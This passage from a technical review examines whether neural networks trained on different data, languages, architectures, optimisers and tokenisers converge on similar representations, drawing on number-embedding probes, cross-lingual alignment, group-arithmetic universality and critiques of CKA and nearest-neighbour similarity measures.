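Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 24, with T = 5 and A = 1. If B = 0.1, the numbers with remainder 3 lie between 3.0 and 3.4, and those with remainder 4 lie between 4.0 and 4.4, so four cuts separate the five classes. If B = 10, the numbers with remainder 3 are at 3, 13, 23, 33 and 43, and numbers with every other remainder lie between them. A linear classifier can divide a line into at most five intervals, one for each remainder, so it gets at most 9 of the 25 numbers right.

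Yet the strength of the spectrum at period 5 and its overtones is the same in both cases. That strength depends only on how far apart the class averages are, and changing B moves all five averages by the same amount. With a thousand numbers and T = 10, accuracy can be at most 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Real embeddings have many dimensions, so the outcome depends on whether the periodic signal lies in the same directions as other variation among the numbers. A Fourier spectrum loses this information because it adds up the strength of each frequency over all dimensions.

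The theorem also states that no linear classifier can beat chance without any strength at period T or its overtones, which is slightly too strong. Suppose the numbers 0 to 5 have the embeddings −1, 0, −1, 0, 2 and 0. The embeddings of the even and odd numbers both average 0, so there is no peak at period 2, but a cut at −0.5 classifies five of the six numbers correctly. However, no linear classifier can be perfect when the class averages coincide, so peaks are necessary for reading off every remainder correctly, though they are not sufficient.

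### Altering the numbers in the text

Fu and colleagues trained transformers with about 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of educational web text, using a tokeniser that gives every integer from 0 to 999 its own token. Architecture and optimiser stayed the same throughout. They changed the training in four ways:

- **Resampled numbers.** They replaced each number with one drawn at random, keeping only the overall frequency of each number.
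- **Swapped numbers.** They replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of consecutive numbers from other documents. Realistic sequences of numbers survived, but the numbers no longer had anything to do with the words around them.
- **Isolated numbers.** They divided each passage into segments with at most k numbers and prevented the model from looking from one segment into another.
- **Short contexts.** They cut the text into windows of a fixed number of tokens.

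They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which rescales accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 100. At T = 10, the probe on the model trained on the original text scored 85.4, which means it classified 87% of the numbers correctly.

| Training condition | κ at T = 10 |
|---|---|
| Original text | 85.4 |
| At most 8 numbers per segment | 77.2 |
| At most 2 numbers per segment | 53.0 |
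| 1 number per segment | 45.0 |
| Windows of 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| Windows of 8 tokens | 51.7 |
| Windows of 4 tokens | 47.4 |
| Windows of 2 tokens | 40.6 |
| Swapped numbers | 28.8 |
| Resampled numbers | chance |

The Fourier peaks remained after all of these changes, including resampling, which destroys all co-occurrence information about numbers. The frequency of each number is enough to produce them. A list of how often each number appears in the corpus has peaks at the same periods, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

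Remainders depend on much more. Swapping leaves the model with patterns among the numbers, and the score falls from 85.4 to 28.8. Putting one number in each segment leaves only the link between a number and its surrounding words, and the score is 45.0. Neither source alone accounts for the original score, so the two complement each other. Even a window of two tokens, in which the model sees at most one neighbouring token, gives 40.6.

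Isolating single numbers is most similar to erasing the months' co-occurrences, because in both cases the model has to position the items without seeing them together. The circle of months stayed almost intact, while the number probe's score fell by nearly half. One likely reason is that the words around a month indicate the season, whereas the words around a number give less information about its last digit. The measures also differ, since Karkada and colleagues looked for a circle and Fu and colleagues scored a probe.

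Only swapping and resampling alter the text itself. The other two changes limit the model's access to an unaltered text, so they show which information the model uses, not how training on a different corpus would affect it. Comparing swapped, resampled and original text is a clean causal test because the architecture, optimiser and amount of text are the same. In that comparison, changing the statistics of the numbers changed the arrangement of their representations.

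The scores for other moduli show that a linear probe depends heavily on how the embeddings are arranged. For the original text, κ was 96.1 at T = 2 but only 63.5 at T = 5, which corresponds to 71% accuracy. A number's last digit determines its remainder after division by 5, and the probe for T = 10 got the last digit right 87% of the time, so the embeddings do contain the information. But numbers with the same remainder, such as those ending in 3 and those ending in 8, don't lie close enough together for a single linear class to cover both. The probes stayed near chance for T = 3, 7 and 9, which have no factor in common with 10.

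The difference also affected later learning. Fu and colleagues trained two of the models further on adding six-digit and nine-digit numbers, and the model first trained on the original text learned much faster than the one first trained on resampled numbers.

These results make shared frequencies weaker evidence of convergence, including the perfect match that Štefánik and colleagues found among eight released models. Two models can have the same main peaks even if one has learned where numbers occur and the other only how common they are. Geometric convergence is a stricter test, but two models that both score 85 could still have different Gram matrices. Fu and colleagues did not compare these matrices.

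### Word embeddings in two languages

A more drastic change is to replace the entire corpus. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that fully independent training data is unattainable for large released models. One way around this is to compare models trained on different languages, because an English corpus and a Japanese one share almost no sentences.

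The first such tests, which began with Mikolov and co-authors in 2013, used word embeddings. Researchers trained one set of vectors on each language, fitted a linear map from one set to the other, and translated a word by mapping its vector and finding the nearest word in the other language. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as showing that a rotation is often enough to align the two sets approximately. Maps restricted to rotations and reflections usually translate better than unrestricted linear maps.

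That is evidence that distances between vectors are approximately the same in both sets, which a linear map alone would not guarantee. In 2017, Conneau and co-authors published a method that finds the map without a bilingual dictionary. This can work only if the two sets have similar enough shapes to reveal which parts correspond.

Word embeddings trained on different languages often differ in geometry. *On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (2018) tested this by linking words whose embeddings are close together in each language and checking whether the two networks of links match. In general they did not match, even approximately. The success of Conneau and co-authors' method, which assumes similar geometry, depended heavily on the language pair, how comparable the two corpora were, and the embedding algorithm's settings.

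Patra, Moniz and colleagues (2019), in *Bilingual Lexicon Induction with Semi-supervision in Non-Isometric Embedding Spaces*, estimated how much distances differ between pairs of embedding spaces, and found that the spaces match less well when the languages are more distantly related. *IsoVec* (2022) notes that mapping one space onto another works well for closely related languages with good training text on similar subjects. It also shows that adding a term to the training objective can make a linear mapping work even when the texts are mismatched, a case where earlier methods failed. Whether the geometries agree therefore depends on the training objective as well as the text.

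### Language models in different languages

Zhou and colleagues ran the corresponding test on transformers. Their main models come from the Goldfish family, each trained on a single language. The models share an architecture and were trained on comparable amounts of text, but their corpora and vocabularies are separate. An audit found at most 0.1% English in the non-English corpora used for the main analysis. The team gave models in nine languages translations of the same sentences and used CKA to compare the models' hidden states.

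On one standard set of translations, CKA in the last layer averaged 0.78 over the 36 pairs of languages. It fell to 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the sentences on one side so that they no longer matched their translations. CKA was higher for models trained on more text. It also varied by language pair, with 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Difference in syntax was the best single predictor of CKA, with a rank correlation of −0.64.

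Shared architecture cannot explain the gap between matched and shuffled sentences, because shuffling leaves the models unchanged. But shuffling removes more than the match in meaning, since translations are usually similar in length and often share names and numerals. Agreement was also much lower for individual words than for sentences, with an average CKA of 0.38 for matched words and 0.03 for shuffled words. The word-statistics explanation is about individual words, so the sentence figures overstate how well this test supports it.

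Next, the team fitted a rotation between each pair of models on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. After rotation, a sentence's nearest vector in the other model was that of its correct translation 88.7% of the time, against 0.2% without any map. An unrestricted linear map reached 81.4%, so the old finding about word embeddings holds for transformers too. However, the unrestricted map had a lower average squared error than the rotation (0.44 against 0.69), so the two geometries are similar up to rotation but not identical.

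The German model could also use rotated hidden states from the English model. Zhou and colleagues took the English model's hidden state for one country, rotated it and inserted it into the German model in place of another country. This raised the German model's probability for the first country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with 98% for a hidden state from the German model and about 50% for random vectors. The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, but any rise in probability counted, however small.

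Similar results hold outside the Goldfish family. Different groups trained five models of roughly a billion parameters on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The models had an average CKA of 0.71, compared with 0.18 when the sentences were shuffled. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compared BERT models each trained only on English, French or Chinese. It found that they shared a common internal structure, and that the English and French models were generally the most similar.

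### Varying what two corpora share

Natural languages differ in so many ways that it is hard to say which shared property produces the agreement. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, avoided this problem by inventing languages. A hidden symbol expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, until four levels of expansion produce a "sentence" of 16 tokens. Two languages use the same expansion rules at the upper levels but different rules and symbols at the lower ones. The upper levels represent meaning, and the lower levels represent how it is expressed. Two sentences are translations of each other if they share the same upper levels.

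Doshi and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each language and compared how the two models represented translated sentences. They used mKNN and information imbalance, which measures how highly the nearest neighbours in one model rank in the other. On both measures, the models were most alike in the middle layers. They became less alike as the number of shared levels fell from three to two to one. The architecture was the same in all three settings, so the change must come from the data. The experiment is therefore the clearest sign that hidden structure shared by two corpora can make representations similar even when the corpora share no words, though the measures compare neighbourhoods and not exact distances.

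Doshi and colleagues also trained single models on both languages and varied how often sentences mixed the two. Without any mixing, the two languages had similar geometries inside one model but occupied different directions. A linear probe trained to read a hidden symbol from one language failed on the other, however much text the model had seen. With some mixing, the probe could transfer, and the amount of training text this required was inversely proportional to the rate of mixing.

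This fits with a finding about natural languages. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) varied the amount of translated text in the training data of Finnish–English models. The amount had no visible relationship to how similar the two languages' representations were. However, the similarity measure allows a separate linear transformation of each language's representations, so it would not detect whether the languages used the same directions.

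The training text still affects the geometry a model learns. *Double Trouble* (2026) compares models trained on English alone with models trained on English and one of eight other languages. It uses English-only runs with different random seeds to measure how much such models normally differ. Adding a second language changed where English concepts fell along contrasts such as red versus white, even after the researchers aligned the models' English token embeddings.

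### The world as the text records it

Models can therefore learn similar geometries without training on the same sentences, or even the same language. This makes overlapping web text unlikely to be the whole reason released models have similar geometries. It doesn't show that the world alone determines the geometry, because writers in different languages also discuss many of the same subjects in similar ways, and the word-embedding results suggest that agreement falls when two corpora cover different subjects.

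The latent-season model separates the time of year, which is a property of the world, from the function g, which describes how strongly words in the text follow the seasons. Any corpus with enough seasonal words should put the months in a circle, but g determines the strength of each wave, and therefore the distances between months. Those distances stay the same if every seasonal word shifts by six months relative to the calendar, so a corpus from Australia, where people ski in July, could give the same distances as one from Norway, where they ski in January.

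## Changing the architecture, optimiser and tokeniser

The opposite experiment keeps the training text fixed and changes the model. If the data alone determine the geometry, two models trained on the same text should arrange their vectors in the same way, even if their architectures, optimisers and tokenisers differ. Most of the evidence again concerns numbers, because Fu and colleagues varied all three.

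### The same peaks everywhere

Fu and colleagues first surveyed models that others had trained. These were five transformers (GPT-2, gpt-oss, Llama 3, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3), four language models with other designs (Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear) and two older sets of word embeddings (GloVe and FastText). In all eleven, the number embeddings have Fourier peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

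Spectral convergence, the sharing of these peaks, therefore seems not to depend on the learner. But it is also easy to achieve, since the raw frequencies of the numbers have the same peaks.

### One corpus, several architectures

Geometric convergence, where a linear classifier can read off a number's remainder, is harder to achieve. Fu and colleagues tested which architectures achieve it by training several on the same unaltered web text with the same tokeniser. A transformer can use every earlier token directly when processing each token. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, two recent recurrent designs, carry forward a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens and update it with a linear rule at each token. The LSTM, a recurrent network from 1997, uses a nonlinear update.

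The table gives the probe's κ for the last digit (T = 10), where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect accuracy. Muon and AdamW are optimisers, the procedures that turn errors into changes in the weights.

| Architecture | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not run | near chance |

Word2vec, trained on the same text, scored 29.3. Embeddings computed from a table of PMI values, with negative values set to zero, scored 27.1. Both methods reached only about a third of the transformer's best score, even though the derivations from word statistics apply most directly to them. Pairwise co-occurrence therefore seems to account for only part of the geometry that language models learn for numbers.

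The LSTM scored near chance at every modulus, although its Fourier strength at period 10 was greater than the transformer's. This happened because a linear classifier works only if numbers with the same last digit scatter little around their average in the directions that separate the ten averages, and a Fourier peak does not guarantee that.

Suppose each number has two coordinates, and the average positions of the odd and even numbers are 2 apart. Within each class, the coordinates follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second. A straight line can separate odd from even almost perfectly if the averages differ along the second coordinate, but the best line classifies about 54% correctly if they differ along the first. The Fourier strength at period 2 is the same in both cases.

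The LSTM resembles the second case. Its largest within-class variance was 8,569 times its smallest. Even in the direction that best separates the ten classes, its ratio of between-class to within-class variance was about a hundredth of the transformer's. Its spectrum also closely followed the raw frequencies of the numbers, so its embeddings probably contain little information about numbers beyond how common they are.

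Much of the LSTM's failure disappeared when Fu and colleagues gave it residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output and are standard in modern language models. The ratio of variances fell to 1,048, and κ rose to 39 at T = 10 and to 85 at T = 2. The original LSTM was smaller than the other models, with about 101 million weights outside its embedding table against at least 185 million in the others, but these residual connections add no weights. Its failure therefore came largely from how its layers were connected, not from recurrence or small size.

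### Hidden states in recurrent networks

Other experiments confirm that recurrent networks can learn much the same structure as transformers. In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) trained small networks on artificial sequences whose best possible predictor is known. This predictor keeps a running belief about the hidden state of the process, and these beliefs form a definite pattern of points, in one case a fractal. The researchers fitted a linear map plus a shift from each network's hidden states to these points.

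In both transformers and LSTMs, the angles between the mapped points matched the theoretical angles almost exactly, with R² between 0.99 and 1. Simpler recurrent networks produced essentially the same patterns, while networks with random weights gave a poor fit. But the map could stretch and shear, so the result shows that these architectures contain the same pattern only up to a linear transformation. Distances in the original hidden states may still differ.

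*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a reason to expect that different architectures do not always learn the same geometry. The training sequences combined five independent hidden processes. A network could represent 95% of the variation in about 10 dimensions by tracking each process separately, but would need 136 to track every combination. The transformers learned the lower-dimensional representation, as did simple recurrent networks with 32-dimensional hidden states. When the recurrent networks had 64-dimensional hidden states, linear regression could still recover all five processes, but the variation spread over about 16 dimensions.

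A similar contrast appears in full-sized language models. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared the transformers Pythia and Falcon with Mamba models of the same sizes and tokenisers. A single principal component accounts for a large share of the variation in the transformers' hidden states, while the variation in Mamba's is spread much more evenly.

The hybrid model Jamba2 combines the attention layers that define a transformer with Mamba layers. The first component's share rises after each attention layer and falls over the Mamba layers that follow. Every layer learned from the same text in the same training run, so the text cannot explain this rise and fall.

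Ben-Artzy and Schwartz used CKA to compare the two architectures' hidden states on sentences that express one kind of fact, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital. Similarity was high within each kind of fact and much lower over general text. A token's ten nearest neighbours were also largely the same across the models.

Before applying CKA, however, the researchers rescaled each model's hidden states so that they varied equally in all directions over a general corpus. This removes any stretch that separates the two models, so CKA then tests whether their representations are the same up to a linear map. By design, the test ignores the difference in spread that the researchers found in the first half of the study.

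### Same data, different optimiser

The optimiser also affects how easily a probe can read the numbers. Switching from AdamW to Muon raised the transformer's score by 13 points and Gated DeltaNet's by 8, but lowered Mamba-2's by about 3. A linear probe of this kind would score the same on two models with the same Gram matrix, so a gap as large as the transformer's suggests different geometries. Some of the gap may be variation between runs, though. Fu and colleagues used only one learning rate for each optimiser, and other rates might have changed the ranking.

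In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu and colleagues (2025) argue that we should expect such effects because a neural network's loss has many minima, and different optimisers can lead to different ones.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, describe how the optimiser can affect the order in which a network learns patterns. Each change to a weight matrix is a sum of patterns, some strong and some weak. Plain gradient descent keeps their different strengths, while Muon makes them equal. In linear networks that start from small weights, gradient descent therefore learns the data's patterns one at a time, strongest first, while a simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed and finishes the weak ones first.

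If training stops early, gradient descent may therefore have learned only the slow waves of the months, while Muon may have learned part of every wave.

Dragutinović and colleagues also found a case where the difference persists after training converges. Their network had seven input sources and seven output channels joined by one shared hidden layer. Every source presented the same four items, each in its own code. During training, each source appeared with only two of the output channels.

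With stochastic gradient descent, the network learned one common representation. Its shared layer used about four dimensions, one for each item, and the network gave correct answers for pairings that were not in the training data. The simplified Muon fitted the same training pairings equally well, but the network learned a collection of separate solutions that used many more dimensions and failed on the new pairings.

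This mechanism does not predict the scores for numbers. Muon's emphasis on weak patterns might help a transformer learn last digits, but it should then have helped Mamba-2 too. The theory also compares Muon with plain gradient descent, whereas Fu and colleagues compared it with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight.

### How the tokeniser sets the problem

To study the tokeniser, Fu and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter transformers from random weights on nothing but sums, written as a + b = c, and scored only the answer. One set of sums had numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokeniser splits into groups of three. The other contained only numbers and totals up to 999, each with its own token. They ran each set with both optimisers and two random seeds.

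All the runs on nine-digit sums produced sharp peaks and near-perfect probe accuracy at T = 2, 5 and 10. In the three-digit runs, the positions of the peaks depended on the optimiser and the seed, and probe accuracy stayed near chance. Only one of the two AdamW seeds produced a model that learned to add pairs of numbers that were not in its training data.

The difference arises when two groups of three digits add up to more than 999. In 457,812 + 125,340 = 583,152, the last groups add up to 1,152, so the model has to output the token 152, the remainder after division by 1,000, and carry the 1. Splitting numbers into groups therefore turns a long sum into several small problems in modular arithmetic.

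A wave suits this problem if its period divides 1,000. For example, 812 + 340 is 1,152, which becomes 152 once the overflow of 1,000 is dropped. On a circle of period 10, 812 is at 72 degrees and 340 is at 0, so their angles add up to 72 degrees, the correct position for 152. On a circle of period 7, the angles add up to the position for remainder 4, but 152 has remainder 5. Dropping 1,000 changes the remainder because 1,000 is not a multiple of 7. Single-token sums up to 999 don't overflow, so a wave of any period works, as does a representation with no waves.

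The models use the same embedding table for input and output tokens, so this pressure on the answers directly shapes the number embeddings. As a check, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenisers. The peaks and readable remainders appeared with the tokeniser that splits numbers into groups of three digits, but neither appeared with the one that gives most six-digit numbers a single token.

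*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) separates the tokens a model reads from those it writes. When the model wrote a three-digit result one digit at a time, starting with the units, linear probes could find only the units digit in its hidden states. When it wrote the whole result as one token, the probes could find all three digits by the last layer. Changing the form of the input did not change this pattern.

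The base of the numerals also matters. On six-digit sums in base 10, Fu and colleagues found that probes read the remainders modulo T perfectly for T = 2, 5 and 10. In base 15, the probes could read the remainders for T = 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance.

Fu and colleagues attribute this to how each base factors. Arithmetic modulo 10 splits into independent problems modulo 2 and modulo 5, and arithmetic modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and modulo 5, but arithmetic modulo 16 doesn't split this way because 16 is a power of 2. This explanation seems incomplete, because the last part of a base-16 sum is still a remainder modulo a power of 16, and waves of period 2, 4, 8 or 16 would all fit it.

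These runs show that the tokeniser can determine whether models trained on arithmetic converge. They provide less evidence about ordinary text, where Fu and colleagues used a single tokeniser in all their controlled runs.

### When the data leave a choice

In three-digit addition, the training data permit many solutions, and which one a model learns depends on chance. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied such cases systematically by training small networks to combine two elements of a mathematical group. In one group, the elements are the 120 ways of reordering five objects, and combining two means carrying out one after the other. Another example is addition modulo 113.

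According to their analysis, every network used the same general method:

1. The embedding table assigns each element a matrix from one of the group's irreducible representations, the basic sets of matrices that multiply as the elements combine.
2. The hidden layer multiplies the matrices of the two inputs.
3. The output layer compares the product with the matrix of every possible answer and gives the right one the highest score.

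The method held for seven groups and two architectures, a transformer and a simpler network with one hidden layer. But a group has several irreducible representations, and networks differed in which they used. Across 50 runs with the same architecture and data, on the group of reorderings of five objects, most networks learned two representations, usually the same one-dimensional and four-dimensional pair. Others learned different or additional ones, and none learned the six-dimensional one. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than the simpler networks.

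Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality. Networks learn solutions from the same family, but the particular solutions vary between networks, so you can't tell from analysing one network which features another will have.

For addition modulo 113, the members of the family are waves with different numbers of cycles. A network that uses the one-cycle wave puts 0 and 1 about 3 degrees apart on its circle, while a network that uses the 40-cycle wave puts them about 127 degrees apart. Both networks can add, but different numbers are neighbours on their circles.

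Later studies describe the computation differently. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) concludes that networks divide these groups into cosets, which are shifted copies of a subgroup. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes one template for all the architectures it examines. The frequencies in that template are also random.

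The theory of word statistics suggests why months differ from modular addition. In modular addition, every pair of numbers is equally valid, and the data don't favour any wave over another. In text, the slow waves of the months have the largest eigenvalues, so any model biased towards strong patterns will learn them first. The random choices in group arithmetic are therefore poor evidence against a shared circle of months, but better evidence about concepts for which several arrangements fit the text equally well.

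### What depends on the learner

With every learner tried so far, models trained on ordinary text have waves with the same main periods. This is the weakest grade of sameness. Whether remainders can be read from those waves depends on the architecture, and how well they can be read also depends on the optimiser. Distances depend on the learner even more clearly, since transformers and Mamba models spread their variation differently.

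A defender of the data explanation can reply that competent modern architectures agree. The LSTM without residual connections is an obsolete design, and the controlled models were trained only briefly. Fu and colleagues probed eight released models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters, and all eight had a κ of at least 98 at T = 2, 5 and 10. The table shows six of them.

| Model | Parameters | κ at T = 10 | κ at T = 3 | κ at T = 7 |
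|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 99.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3 billion | 99.8 | 34.3 | −7.1 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 99.9 | 99.4 | 5.7 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7 billion | 100.0 | 48.5 | −8.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 100.0 | 99.8 | −10.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 99.9 | 98.8 | 84.4 |

GPT-2 is smaller than the controlled transformers but does better on last digits, so the gaps between architectures and optimisers in those runs may partly reflect too little training. The reply is therefore convincing for last digits, but weaker for remainders that decimal notation does not show. At T = 3, models that do equally well on last digits range from chance to nearly perfect, and only DeepSeek-V3 does well at T = 7. Larger and newer models tend to do better, which is consistent with the view that capable models converge, but eight models trained on different data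 cannot settle the question.

Modern transformers can be exceptions too. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 32B was the only model in its survey whose number embeddings barely showed the wave pattern. The defender also needs a measure of competence that does not depend on number embeddings, such as how well a model predicts text. Otherwise, any model that fails to converge could count as incompetent. Good probe scores also do not establish that the distances between representations are equal across models. For numbers, the best evidence on distances is still the RSA comparison by Štefánik and colleagues, which includes only transformers.

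## Measuring similarity across whole models

The PRH is a claim about representations in general, but months, numbers and stars are a small and favourable sample of them. To test it, researchers give two models a broad range of inputs and summarise how similar their representations are in a single score. By 2026, teams using overlapping sets of models and images had drawn conflicting conclusions from such scores, largely because they computed them differently.

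### Two scores that can disagree

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole Gram matrices. To compute it, subtract each model's average vector from all its vectors, then take the inner product of every pair. If the result for inputs i and j is K(i, j) in one model and L(i, j) in the other, then

CKA = Σ K(i, j) L(i, j) ÷ √[Σ K(i, j)² × Σ L(i, j)²]

where each sum runs over all i and j. The score is 1 if the two geometries match up to rotation and overall scale. Every pair of inputs contributes, but pairs with large inner products contribute most.

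Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN) ignores the distances and uses only the lists of neighbours. If N(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i in one model, and N′(i) is the same for the other model, then

mKNN = the average over i of |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| ÷ k

where |N(i) ∩ N′(i)| is the number of inputs that appear in both sets.

Suppose three invented models represent five words with a single number each.

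| | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
|---|---|---|---|
| oak | 0 | 4 | 40 |
| elm | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| cat | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| dog | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| tax | 40 | 40 | 6 |

Each model here gives a word one number, so CKA is the squared correlation between the two models' columns. CKA is 0.97 between P and Q, but no word has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so mKNN with k = 1 is 0. Each word has the same nearest neighbour in P as in R, so mKNN is 1 for that pair, but CKA is only 0.19.

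In P and Q, "tax" is so far from the other words that it dominates the calculation, and CKA hardly changes when "oak" and "dog" swap places. In R, the two trees are still close together and so are the two animals, but the trees have moved far away and "tax" is now near the animals.

The choice of k matters as much as the choice of measure. The mKNN between P and Q is 0 at k = 1, 0.7 at k = 2, 0.93 at k = 3 and 1 at k = 4. It is always 1 at k = 4, because each word's neighbours are then all the other words.

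### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 image models with one another. They counted how many of 19 classification tasks each model could solve, then computed mKNN with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved many tasks gave the photographs similar neighbours, while weak models differed both from the strong ones and from each other.

This comparison may confound competence with training data. Of the 78 models, 49 were small networks with the same architecture and objective, trained on different datasets, many of them synthetic. Networks trained on synthetic images would probably do worse on the tasks and also arrange real photographs unusually in their representations.

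The better-known comparison is between image models and language models. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, gave each image to an image model and its caption to a language model, and again computed mKNN with k = 10. They represented each caption by the average of its token vectors. Because they did not know which layers would match, they compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

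Language models that were better at predicting text scored higher, as did larger image models. CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, scored highest. The top score was about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for random pairing and 1 for a perfect match. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or weak alignment with major differences.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (PRH) used mKNN partly because CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. The paper suggests that the exact similarity between two unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. When CKA was restricted to nearest neighbours, the trend became clearer as the neighbourhoods shrank. The original evidence for the PRH was therefore about nearest neighbours, whereas the PMI argument behind it predicts that all distances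 match.

### Chance similarity in wide and deep models

Larger models can score higher on similarity measures for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two, width and depth.

Width is the number of coordinates in a representation. For two unrelated sets of random vectors with d independent coordinates and n inputs, the expected CKA is roughly d ÷ (n + d). With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.11 for 128 coordinates, 0.5 for 1,024 and 0.89 for 8,192, the greatest width in the PRH comparison. Random vectors with 8,192 coordinates are nearly at right angles to one another, so the Gram matrices of two unrelated sets are almost the same. Hidden states vary mostly in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, which lowers their chance score, but it still tends to rise with width. For mKNN, the chance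 score is k ÷ (n − 1) at any width.

Researchers keep the best score over all pairs of layers, so deeper models tend to score higher by chance. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, while models with 12 and 80 layers have 960. The highest of 960 chance scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by calibration. They shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best pair of layers, and did this many times. The threshold τ is the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceed. A raw score s then becomes

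(s − τ) ÷ (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ.

They applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models and measured how strongly each score rose with the language model's ability. After calibration, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA and from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which measures the mismatch left after the best rotation. For mKNN, it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs of inputs showed no alignment after calibration, so the models' representations seemed to match in which inputs were neighbours but not in how far apart those inputs were.

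Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge to shared local neighbourhoods but not to a shared global geometry. A correlation of 0.45 is still well above zero, and they say the result neither supports nor disproves global convergence.

### Larger galleries and finer comparisons

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) questions the evidence that still held after calibration. It argues that an image's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 images are not very close to it. If the collection contains few cars, a photograph of a car will have other vehicles as neighbours in almost any model. Alexei Efros, one of the paper's coauthors, had already objected to the use of Wikipedia captions.

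They kept the same 1,024 images and captions as queries but searched for neighbours in much larger collections, called galleries. The table shows the overlap between the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA 3B.

| Gallery size | k = 10 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

In a large gallery, each model finds closer matches, but different ones. The image model might pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption that names the same make of car. The overlap stayed stable when k, the number of neighbours compared, was always 1% of the gallery. The two models therefore agree on broad categories but not on the details within them.

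Some pairs of models still agree as neighbourhoods shrink. As the gallery grew, the overlap between two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62 at k = 1, and the overlap between two sizes of DINOv2 stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. DINOv2 and CLIP agreed less than models from one family, but their overlap was still far more stable than the overlap between images and text. Replacing the captions with descriptions of about 500 words raised the image-text scores but did not stop their decline, so poor captions are not the main cause.

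The gallery also affects whether better language models have higher similarity scores. With a million images and k = 10, they no longer clearly did, though the trend returned when the neighbours were the nearest 1%. Koepke and colleagues then repeated the original test with 55 language models, many of them newer. When they measured ability with reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, the newer models' overlap with DINOv2 levelled off instead of continuing the earlier trend. The trend partly continued when they measured ability by how well the models predicted text or by a commonsense benchmark.

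To find which components the models agreed on, the researchers rebuilt each model's representations of ImageNet photographs and their captions using only the strongest principal components. The RSA score between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 with three components and 0.55 with all of them. Each model's own ordering of distances depended on the weaker components, so they were not noise, but the two models arranged them differently. CKA fell by only 0.01, because the top three components made up 80% of its weight. A high CKA between an image model and a language model can therefore mean that they share little beyond a few broad contrasts.

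### Shared links and shared distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' comparison changed two things at once. mKNN is local and uses only the identity of the neighbours, while CKA is global and uses numerical values. Either difference could explain why the CKA trend disappeared.

To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs into one network. In model P above, the tree links oak to elm, elm to cat, cat to dog, and dog to tax. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

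On the same 204 pairs, tree overlap rose with model size after calibration, as mKNN did. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across pairs. You et al. concluded that models converge on relations among inputs at local and global scales.

They then required distances to match as well. They put both models on a common scale and gave each shared link a weight that shrank as its lengths in the two models diverged. A 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to 0.91 at the most tolerant setting, 0.39 at the next, and almost zero at the third. At these settings, the average scores fell to about 84%, 37% and 6% of their original values. The scores also rose less with model size as the requirement became stricter, and the same happened with video and text.

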